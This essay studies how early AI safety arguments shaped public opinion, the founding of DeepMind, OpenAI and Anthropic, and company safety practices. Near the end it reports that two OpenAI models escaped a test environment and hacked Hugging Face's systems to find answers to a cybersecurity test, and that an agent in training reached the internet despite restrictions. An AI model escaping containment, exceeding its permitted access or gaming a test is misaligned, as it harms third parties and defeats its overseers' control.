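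### Legislators and AI experts

When there are few officials to study, researchers can randomise which topics they brief each one on. Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, did this in a southern US state legislature. Zelizer prepared briefings on 16 bills and met about 75 legislators, briefing each on four bills picked at random. Each legislator's other 12 bills served as the comparison. An interview in the Niskanen Center's *policymakers follow informed expertise* introduces the work as "an optimistic account of lawmakers". A similar design might suit studies of the heads of AI companies, since there are even fewer of them.

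In late 2021, Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff worked with an AI think tank to test messages about AI policy by emailing more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. According to *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, the emails contained a story, expert information or background on the think tank. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* reports that stories mattered as much as expert information in getting offices to engage with the emails. Engagement is evidence that offices noticed the message, but not that they believed it or changed a law.

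Campaigners have claimed larger successes without a control group. The forum post *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* credits a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI with persuading over a hundred parliamentarians to publicly back AI safety measures. Some might have done so without being asked. If the team had approached parliamentarians in random order and, halfway through, compared support among those it had and had not yet approached, it could have estimated its effect with almost no extra effort.

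Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts. Each read one of four passages, assigned at random. Three were warnings, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the programmer Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a magazine article on AI that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment would probably have missed a modest effect.

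Field also found that experts who knew more about AI safety research were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research, but people who were already worried may have been more likely to read it. The randomly assigned readings were a fairer test of Field's suggestion and did not clearly support it.

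### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics argue that warnings about extinction distract from harm that AI is already causing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes the reasoning in more detail. According to the argument, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, and turns the attention of companies and politicians to future systems, so society neglects problems such as biased algorithms and misinformation.

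In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether messages about existential risk reduce public concern about present harms. They ran three experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 3,000 Americans and Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, while a control group saw none.

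The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms.

| Rating of present harms | Scale | First measured | Repeated in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1–5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
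| Likelihood within ten years | 1–10 | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Size of the impact if they occur | 1–10 | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 points supports the distraction argument. However, Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and chance alone would make three or four of that many look significant at the 5% level. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed significance, and the larger June experiment found no fall. The two estimates average to a drop of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which would be small even if it were real. People in the June experiment also considered present harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had seen.

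This is good evidence that alarming headlines do not make the public care much less about present harms. But most of the argument that Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct is about money and political attention, which are limited. A voter can worry more about both extinction and bias, but a committee that spends a morning on one has less time for the other. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the boom in AI investment, and think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but the point is reasonable. To test the political part of the argument, researchers could brief randomly chosen legislators on extinction and count how often they later raised present harms.

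### Belief without action

People who accept a warning may still behave as before. *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* describes an experiment with 993 respondents, about half of whom received information that AI tools could erode quantitative skills. Before the experiment, both groups thought the tools helped. Afterwards, the informed group thought unrestricted use was harmful in the long run, and the groups differed by 0.43 standard deviations. The information had virtually no effect on demand for the tools, but it increased support for restricting them collectively. Parents may have been unwilling to let their own children fall behind while others kept using the tools. If AI companies have the same fear about their competitors, a warning could convince their leaders without changing what the companies do.

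Making a danger feel personal does not reliably change policy views either. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues had people write stories with an AI system's help about how a distant risk might affect their own lives. One experiment used a scenario in which cuts to medical training delayed a specialist appointment by 14 months, and the other used one in which hackers attacked satellites. Compared with reading an expert's story, writing one made the two risks feel closer by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. Support for protecting satellites rose by 0.54 standard deviations, but support for science funding rose by only 0.16. People may have had firmer opinions about science funding, but the policy questions also differed between the experiments, so the comparison is not exact.

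Researchers can get closer to real behaviour by measuring actions that take time or money. *The narrative of policy change* (Page, Ruebeck and Walsh, 2023) reports a climate experiment with about 6,000 people. Facts about a new US climate law did not increase activism, but a short fictional film about campaigners increased donations to lobbying groups by 19% and searches for information about climate marches by 54%.

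Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that existential risk is a poor subject for mobilising the public. They repeatedly showed 1,063 Americans four messages from a set of 18 and asked which of the four were the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. The study measured which messages people preferred, but not whether any message changed their minds or led them to act. Its results are consistent with Hoes and Gilardi's, because a message can raise concern and still be less compelling than one about children.

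Voters may already support AI regulation without treating AI as a priority. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely US voters by an advocacy group, respondents chose mandatory safety standards over every alternative offered. But in surveys that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, people rank AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. A warning that slightly increases support for regulation in an experiment may therefore not change what politicians do unless it also makes voters care more about the subject.

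### One message and many years

Early AI safety arguments reached people repeatedly over many years, through books, friends and colleagues, so the effect of one message is a poor guide to their combined effect. Suppose each message raises concern by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, and someone receives one a year for ten years. If none of the effect fades, concern rises by 2.5 points, which is more than half the scale. If half of the accumulated effect fades each year, the total increase never exceeds 0.5 points. The AI experiments cannot distinguish these cases, because Hoes and Gilardi report no later follow-up and Field acknowledges not having tested whether changes of opinion last.

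People also hear opposing messages, which companies can send for as long as campaigners send warnings. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans in which positive messages about AI's environmental impact reduced support for regulation.

By 2024 many people in the control groups had probably already heard that AI might cause extinction, so the experiments measure the effect of hearing it again. The first encounter may matter more. At the Harvard talk, people who had heard little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 percentage points on average, while the ten self-described experts lowered theirs by 4. But people who heard the argument in 2005 had seen far less capable AI and may have found the argument easier to dismiss. Repeated surveys, such as those the Existential Risk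 Observatory has run since December 2022, can track awareness but cannot separate the effect of warnings from the effect of progress in AI.

Averages can also hide large effects on the few people who matter most. If a warning moves one reader in a thousand by four points, the full length of the scale, and no one else, the average rises by 0.004 points. No experiment with a few thousand participants could detect that, yet that one reader might start an organisation or fund a field of research. Trippenbach and colleagues advise against talking to the public about extinction, but they remark that early warnings of mortal danger moved the AI safety community to act, and that its members are unusual in this respect.

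## The founding of the AI companies

A few early readers of AI safety arguments later started AI companies. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and several others founded OpenAI in California in 2015, and a group of its researchers left to found Anthropic in 2021. The arguments may have led them to start companies that would not otherwise have existed. Alternatively, somebody might have started such companies anyway, and the arguments only gave them unusual features, such as nonprofit status or an ethics board.

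Three people did most to develop the arguments about AI risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who co-founded the institute now called MIRI in 2000, argued that an AI able to improve itself could quickly become far more capable than people. He argued that it would then pursue whatever goal it had, at people's expense if necessary, unless its designers had first learned how to give it the right one. Shane Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand, called AI the "number 1 risk for this century" in 2011, according to NZEdge's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist*. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought such arguments to a wide audience with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which argues that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and stop people from switching it off.

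### Messages, testimony and interviews

Private messages from the time are the best evidence of the founders' reasons, because the writers did not know how events would turn out and mostly did not expect outsiders to read them. Sworn testimony is the next best, because lying under oath is a crime and lawyers can confront witnesses with their own emails, but the witnesses are recalling events from years ago. Interviews given after a company has succeeded are the weakest evidence, since founders can choose the most flattering story and nobody cross-examines them.

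All three kinds of evidence exist for OpenAI, because Musk sued Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Microsoft in 2024, claiming they had betrayed the company's charitable mission. The case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. For DeepMind and Anthropic, most of the evidence comes from interviews.

The witnesses had a lot at stake. Musk, who had launched the competing company xAI in 2023, wanted about $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal from OpenAI's board. Altman was defending a company worth $852 billion, and Brockman's share could be worth more than $30 billion, according to KTVU's *Live updates* from the courthouse. Musk's lawyers also cited former colleagues who had accused Altman of dishonesty. After Altman's first day on the stand, Axios judged in *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* that neither side's account of itself was reassuring.

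*Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the jury found Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits of the complaint. The verdict therefore does not help decide whose account is more accurate.

### DeepMind's first investor

Legg lectured on general AI in London in 2009. The next year he and Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran in San Francisco. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any cognitive task a person can, but few investors were interested.

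*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a *New York Times* article based on interviews with more than 80 people, describes how Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel at a party at Thiel's home. Hassabis had spent a year preparing for the meeting and planned to win Thiel over by talking about chess. Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million, becoming DeepMind's first major investors.

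If early AI safety arguments led the founders to start DeepMind, they must have known the arguments beforehand. The claim passes this hoop test, since all three founders had some connection to Yudkowsky, but the test is easy to pass. Legg told TIME that for more than two decades he had been predicting human-level AI by about 2028, which means he made the forecast not long after Yudkowsky began writing. Someone with that forecast might well have tried to build AGI without anybody's warning.

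It is easier to imagine history without Yudkowsky's introduction than without the arguments. Someone who spends a year preparing for one meeting would probably have found another way to get it. If Thiel had said no, however, DeepMind might have struggled to find another investor. According to a LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a biography of Hassabis, Thiel invested partly because the idea was contrarian, and stopped by late 2012 because AI had become too expensive and too mainstream. His change of mind gives a rough limit on how long a refusal would have delayed DeepMind's funding. If AI was unfashionable in 2010 and mainstream by the end of 2012, founders who kept trying would have found money within about two years, though they might have given up first.

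The evidence that safety concerns shaped DeepMind's sale is stronger. Google and Facebook both wanted to buy the company, and the founders insisted that nobody use its technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee any AGI. Metz and colleagues report that Facebook offered the founders more money but refused the conditions, so they sold to Google for $650 million. Their choice is close to a smoking gun, because founders who cared only about the price would have sold to Facebook, but an independent board would also have protected the founders' own influence after the sale.

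### The emails behind OpenAI

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about "whether it's possible to stop humanity from developing AI". He had concluded that it almost certainly wasn't, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology on behalf of the world. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

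In June Altman sent a fuller plan. Safety would be "a first-class requirement", and a five-person board, including Musk and Bill Gates, would govern the technology. Researchers' financial rewards would not depend on what they built, which Altman thought would remove some of the conflict. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

Both men had encountered the arguments by then. Musk had publicly recommended *Superintelligence* in August 2014, and Altman did the same in February 2015. According to a reader's comment on the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, both also met Bostrom at least once in 2015. The explanation therefore passes its hoop test. The May email supports it further, because people do not normally ask whether humanity can be stopped from developing something they think is harmless.

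But Altman was asking for the support of Musk, a rich man who had already warned the public about AI, so Altman had a reason to stress the danger whether or not he believed in it. His email to Musk of 20 November is better evidence, because it describes a binding rule, which would restrict the organization more than a statement of concern would. Altman wrote that the bylaws would require the board's consent before the release of "any technology that potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and that researchers' contracts would refer to the rule. However, the email records a plan and not the final bylaws.

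Some illustrative numbers show how much these two emails prove. One explanation is that Altman really feared AI, and its rival is that talk of safety was a way to attract Musk. Suppose that the May email had a probability of 0.5 if the fear was real and 0.25 if it was not, and that the figures for the November email are 0.3 and 0.05. The likelihood ratios are 2 and 6. Starting from even odds, the two emails together raise the odds to

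1 × 2 × 6 = 12,

a probability of about 92%. However, the same man wrote both emails to the same reader. Someone who had flattered Musk's fears in May would be likelier to do so again in November, so 0.15 may be fairer than 0.05. The second ratio then falls to 2 and the probability to 80%.

Other emails add a little evidence. In January 2016 a correspondent whose name is blacked out warned Musk that publishing AI research openly could increase the risk to the world, and linked to an essay on the subject. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, replied the same morning that if AI's abilities might jump suddenly, openness could help someone unscrupulous build an unsafe AI, so OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. Sutskever evidently took the argument seriously, though he also noted that openness was useful for recruiting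 in the meantime.

Even if the founders' fear was real, they might have started an AI company without it. Altman funded startups for a living, and AI was attractive to investors. But an ordinary startup would have found it harder to hire. A list that Brockman compiled in February 2016 shows that Facebook had verbally offered one founding researcher about $1.25 million a year, while OpenAI paid its founding team $275,000 plus some Y Combinator stock. When DeepMind tried to outbid OpenAI just before the launch, Altman reported that recruits were unmoved because DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. The mission seems to have mattered a great deal to them, although its promise of openness may have drawn them more than fear of AI did.

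OpenAI was founded in 2015 as a nonprofit with a public pledge of $1 billion, and it probably would not have been founded in that form without the early AI safety arguments. Even without them, another well-funded startup aiming at AGI would probably have appeared within a few years.

### The quarrel with Larry Page

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026), Musk told the jury that OpenAI essentially came about because of a discussion with Google's co-founder Larry Page. Page had called him a "specieist" for putting humanity's survival ahead of AI's.

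Metz and colleagues, who spoke to two of the guests, report that Musk and Page quarrelled about AI at Musk's birthday party in July 2015. Page described a future in which many kinds of intelligence compete and the best one wins, and Musk objected that the machines would destroy humanity. But Altman had already proposed the project that became OpenAI that May, and Musk had agreed to the detailed plan on 24 June. The quarrel came too late to explain OpenAI's origin, so that explanation fails a hoop test, unless Musk was thinking of an earlier argument with Page.

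The quarrel could still explain why Musk backed the plan so heavily. In November Brockman and Altman planned to announce $100 million in funding. Musk told them to say $1 billion and offered to cover whatever others did not provide. In an email that OpenAI has published, he said he wanted the larger number to avoid "sounding hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending. *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he eventually gave about $38 million.

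Musk's earlier conversation with Hassabis may have mattered more than the one with Page. About three years before the party, Musk told Hassabis that he planned to colonise Mars as a refuge from dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work only if superintelligent machines did not follow people there. According to Metz and colleagues, Musk had not thought of that, and he soon invested in DeepMind to stay close to the technology. If this account is right, Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, passed the warning on to Musk, who later co-founded OpenAI.

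Musk told the jury that OpenAI's nonprofit status was the whole basis for his donations. But in his reply to Altman's email about the bylaws, which OpenAI has also published, he suggested that an ordinary corporation with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. The reply deserves more weight than the testimony because Musk wrote it in 2015, before he had a lawsuit to win. The nonprofit was Altman's idea, which he had proposed in the same email where he asked whether anyone could stop AI.

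### Anthropic's split from OpenAI

Dario Amodei led OpenAI's work on GPT-3, a large language model released in 2020. Metz and colleagues write that Amodei was unhappy with Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI because it was making the company too commercial. Five people told them that Amodei and other researchers asked the board to remove Altman and left when it refused. About 15 people then set up Anthropic, intending to build AI under very tight controls.

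Amodei disputed part of this account in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He denied that the group left because of the Microsoft deal or because it objected to selling AI, and attributed the split to a disagreement over how to build powerful AI cautiously and honestly. Amodei had a reason to deny objecting to selling AI, since Anthropic had by then accepted $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google, and the five anonymous sources may also have had motives for their version.

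Trial testimony helps date Amodei's concern about safety. Josh Achiam, an OpenAI employee, testified that at a staff meeting in February 2018 he questioned Musk's plan to leave and pursue AGI quickly elsewhere, and that Musk called him a jackass. Amodei later gave Achiam a golden trophy of a jackass with the words "Never stop being a jackass for safety". Achiam has a stake of more than $50 million in OpenAI, and the story makes its staff look careful, but he had no obvious reason to flatter the head of a competing company. If the story is true, Amodei cared about safety before the Microsoft deal and well before the split.

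This evidence passes another hoop test, but it doesn't show whether concern for safety caused the departure. Musk said in July 2026 that the group had lost trust in Altman's leadership. Musk has his own feud with Altman, but distrust of a chief executive is a common reason for senior staff to leave and start a competitor. The early arguments may therefore explain Anthropic's commitment to tight controls better than they explain why its founders quit. They also contributed indirectly to Anthropic's founding by helping to bring about OpenAI, the company its founders left.

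### Deep learning, rivalry and control

Three rival explanations could account for the companies without any warning. The table shows how each fares against the dates and documents.

| Rival explanation | DeepMind, 2010 | OpenAI, 2015 | Anthropic, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in deep learning after 2012 | Came too late | Probably necessary | Probably necessary |
| Commercial rivalry | Few investors cared | Strong over talent, weak over profit | Plausible, but little direct evidence |
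| Wish for control | Little evidence | Strong evidence | Some, in the attempt to remove Altman |

Deep learning, in which AI systems learn skills by analysing large amounts of data, became far more valuable in the autumn of 2012, when Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto showed that such a system could recognise common objects with surprising accuracy. The three then auctioned their services, and Google won with a bid of $44 million against Baidu, Microsoft and DeepMind. One of the students, Ilya Sutskever, later co-founded OpenAI, which would have made little sense without this progress. But progress in deep learning does not explain why OpenAI's founders made it a nonprofit with a safety clause, when the companies already bidding for talent were not nonprofits and had no such clause.

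It also doesn't explain why people who feared AI founded so many of the leading companies. *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor* compares Yudkowsky with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who also predicted AI of human ability but was far more hopeful about it. Kurzweil's work did not catch on in the same way. This hints that Yudkowsky's warning, and not only the forecast that came with it, moved people, although two writers who differed in many other ways make a very small sample.

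Rivalry and the wish for control are harder to separate from the warnings. In February 2016 Musk wrote to Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news, because he thought it wanted one mind to rule the world. Sutskever later told Musk that he and Brockman shared the fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis, according to the list of exhibits in The Tech Emails Files. They would have had little reason to fear this unless they believed that AGI would give its owner enormous power, and the early AI safety arguments had helped to spread that belief.

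Fear of a dictator with AGI is different from fear of an AGI that nobody can control. In the emails of 2015 and 2016, Musk wrote mostly about who would control AI. The account that he feared for humanity's survival comes mainly from testimony and interviews, which are weaker evidence. Musk also wanted control himself. He admitted in court that he had sought a majority stake in OpenAI and four of its seven board seats, but said that his share would have shrunk as others invested. Altman testified that one reason for starting OpenAI was to keep AGI out of any one person's hands. He had a motive to say so in court, but OpenAI's emails from the time contain much the same idea.

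### Whether the warnings sped up AI

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky was by then a fierce critic of AI companies, and Altman may have exaggerated to tease him. The claim about DeepMind matches what Metz and colleagues found.

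Musk has made a similar admission. The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026) reports an interview in which he said he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's grip on AI, and had ended up speeding up the race. He gave Anthropic's split from OpenAI as one effect he had not foreseen. Musk had a grievance, having lost his case against OpenAI two months earlier, and people tend to overrate their own importance in history, but he was also accepting some blame.

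A warning could have this effect because the warner must first persuade people that AI will be extremely powerful before persuading them that it is dangerous. Some readers then decide to build it before someone worse does, as Szilárd did with the atomic bomb. Suleyman has defended this reasoning, telling Metz and colleagues that the goal was to reduce the downsides of AI, not to stop it. Achiam testified that in 2018 he and some colleagues already thought a race towards AGI was unsafe, whoever was running it.

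The usual reply is that the race would have happened anyway. The 2012 auction supports this, since three giant companies were already competing for one small team, and at least two of them were doing so independently of DeepMind. The pay offers on Brockman's list also show that OpenAI's recruits could have worked on AI elsewhere, so to a large extent OpenAI moved talent from one AI company to another.

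The reply that AI was going to happen anyway is weaker than it looks, because part of the race that seemed inevitable was a product of the early arguments. When Altman wrote in May 2015 that AI was probably going to happen anyway, he had Google in mind, which had bought DeepMind the year before. The reply also fits research better than products. Google hurried to release its chatbot Bard only after OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and without OpenAI it might have kept such systems to itself for longer.

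A simple calculation shows what the disagreement is about. All the inputs are guesses, so the results are only illustrative. About 12 years passed between DeepMind's founding and the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Let s be the share of AI progress in those years that came from DeepMind and OpenAI, and r the fraction of their contribution that other companies would have made if these two had not existed. Without them, progress would have run at 1 − s(1 − r) times its actual speed, and reaching the same point would have taken

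12 / (1 − s(1 − r)) years.

If the two companies supplied 30% of the progress and others would have replaced half of that contribution, the same progress would have taken 12 / 0.85 ≈ 14.1 years without them, so they accelerated it by about two years. The table gives the acceleration in years for other assumptions.

| Share of progress from the two companies | Others replace 80% | Others replace 50% | Others replace 20% |
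|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 30% | 0.8 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 4.0 | 8.0 |

These figures assume that neither company would have existed without the early AI safety arguments. If the chance of that is only 50%, the expected acceleration is half as large. Given the competition for researchers, others would probably have done well over half of the research anyway, so an acceleration of a year or less seems more likely than one of four years. The arguments may have brought forward the release of a popular chatbot, and the rush of investment that followed, by more than that.

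Speeding up AI development by a year does not necessarily lose a year's worth of safety. Altman and Musk both argued in 2015 that the alternative was AI under Google's sole control. With one dominant company, development might have been slower but also had less outside scrutiny. But competition gives every company a reason to hurry. Founders who feared AI could have made up for the lost time only if their companies were more careful than the ones that would have taken their place.

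## Safety practices inside AI companies

Outsiders have to infer how careful an AI company is from actions they can date and check, such as employing people to work on safety, letting outsiders test its models, publishing a framework for handling dangerous abilities, and pausing training when something goes wrong. Companies have done all of these to some extent, either because they found the arguments convincing or because they were responding to accidents or to pressure from governments or customers.

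| Practice | Who proposed it | When companies adopted it | Most likely trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety teams | AI safety researchers | OpenAI by 2018 | Argument |
| Outside testing | Safety researchers and the White House | From 2023 | Government pressure |
| Safety frameworks | Safety researchers | Anthropic in 2023, eleven others by 2025 | Argument, then government pressure |
| Pauses in training | Designers of the frameworks | OpenAI in 2026 | Incidents |

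Safety teams are the safety practice easiest to attribute to arguments about AI risk, because they came before most of the other possible causes. By 2018, OpenAI had a team that trained language models on human judgments. OpenAI had no commercial product at the time, and no law required such a team.

Outside testing is harder to attribute. In July 2023 seven companies promised the White House, among other things, that outsiders would test their models for dangers. The promises were to last until regulations covered the same issues, so the companies had reason to expect regulation. By the end of 2024 only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements giving US government testers direct access to their models, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

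### Training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model is trained to give answers that the second model scores highly. The researcher Paul Christiano first wrote about the approach in 2015 and worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He saw it as a first step towards supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. OpenAI later used RLHF to train ChatGPT.

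Christiano assessed the effects of his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical, so the early work probably depended on people who cared about safety. But he thinks somebody would certainly have developed RLHF eventually, because it makes AI more useful. His "wild" guess is that his work sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

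A critic who replied to Christiano's post thought RLHF had a much larger effect, and at first credited ChatGPT with about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. When the two compared assumptions, Christiano guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, and the critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks. The critic attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which implies that RLHF brought powerful AI forward by at least four to eight weeks.

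Christiano and the critic disagreed mainly about what OpenAI would have done without RLHF. Christiano thought that training a model to imitate good conversations would have worked almost as well, and that ChatGPT succeeded largely because it was easy to use. The critic replied that imitation could not reliably stop a chatbot from saying offensive things. Microsoft's Bing chatbot seemed to test this in early 2023, because it behaved badly and one outsider guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. But one participant pointed out that it also repeated itself in ways that other models trained without RLHF did not, which suggested that Microsoft had simply trained it poorly.

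Christiano also argued that the team behind ChatGPT would have adopted RLHF without him. The critic answered that its leader, John Schulman, was concerned about safety, and that Anthropic, which had its own version, employed many of the same people. The critic wanted to see RLHF at a company with no such connection. Such a case would be good evidence that the technique did not depend on the safety researchers, but it is hard to find because staff moved between companies. Geoffrey Irving, for example, led the work at OpenAI before leaving for DeepMind.

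Another commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference. Christiano replied that the main effect of most science and engineering is to make things happen sooner. That can be harmful as well as helpful. RLHF made AI more profitable, and critics worry that it hides bad behaviour without removing the cause. Christiano's main defence is that researchers had to get simple methods working before they could develop better ones. However, he concedes that most of the follow-up work did not do well on models as large as GPT-3. Some of it needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected, so researchers could have worked on something else while they waited for others to develop RLHF.

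RLHF is therefore strong evidence that safety researchers influenced what companies do, but weak evidence that they made AI safer.

### The spread of safety frameworks

A safety framework states which dangerous abilities a company will test for and which safeguards it will need if a model has them. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he developed and pitched the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR published its description of the idea on 26 September 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first framework that month.

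Anthropic (2026) says its framework encouraged others, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones "within a few months". The timing is consistent with that claim, but also with government pressure. DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, the month of an international AI summit in Seoul where 16 companies promised to write one. Four more made the same promise later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the twelve that have published frameworks, including Amazon, Nvidia and the South Korean company Naver, whose founders were not inspired by AI safety arguments. The summit is the simplest explanation for those three companies' frameworks.

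However, by November 2025 eight of the twenty companies that had promised governments a framework had still not published one, including all three Chinese companies, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Laws have since given companies another reason to have one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* takes its definitions from Californian and European law. But these laws drew on the companies' earlier frameworks, so part of the laws' effect is an indirect effect of the original proposal.

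Karnofsky believes that without something very like the framework, Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its rules. Anthropic built filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and strengthening them took cooperation from many teams busy with other priorities.

Customer demand is a poor rival explanation for the filters, because customers complained when the filters blocked harmless requests, and some asked for exemptions. Fear of a scandal is a better explanation, and some other companies have built similar filters. Karnofsky helped design the policy and has an interest in its success, but his account is more credible because it includes failures. He thinks the framework led Anthropic to spend more on security, but perhaps too much on preventing theft of its models and too little on ordinary precautions.

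He also describes a harmful effect of the framework. It appeared to require a pause if a model became dangerous enough and safeguards were not ready, so staff felt enormous pressure to conclude that no model had reached that level. He doesn't think their judgments were unreasonable, but the promise had given them a reason to make unreasonable ones.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause unilaterally. Its main justification, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, was that pausing alone would leave it behind less responsible companies. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), describes the change as abandoning many previous commitments. Karnofsky replies that the policy always allowed for revision and that a long pause was never a core goal. But a critic commenting on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post recalls Anthropic employees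 describing the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. If such assurances led people to press less hard for regulation, the policy may have done harm that Karnofsky's account of the company's internal work leaves out.

### Promises and performance

Wang and colleagues tested whether 16 companies had kept their promises to the White House. They turned eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed on 76% of the scores before discussing the rest.

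The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Those six make up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group. The other ten averaged 41%, and Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, with an average of 17%.

The scores measure what companies disclosed, so a company with good security practices that it kept secret would get no credit for them. The scores can also be too high. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, partly because those that make neither passed automatically.

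Even a perfect score would not show that a commitment changed what a company did. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the difference in scores reflects how easy it was for each group to make the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did differently because of a commitment.

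*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed how much companies had promised by comparing twelve safety frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, using 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched its best competitor on every criterion would have scored 54%. Most of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including pauses, which makes it difficult to tell whether a company has broken a commitment. A company can also fully keep a weak promise, so each study's scores are of little use without the other's.

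### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Two pauses in training followed.

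| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face breach |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, an upcoming model |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it paused some training for two weeks |
| 20 September | An AI agent in training reaches the public internet despite OpenAI's restrictions |
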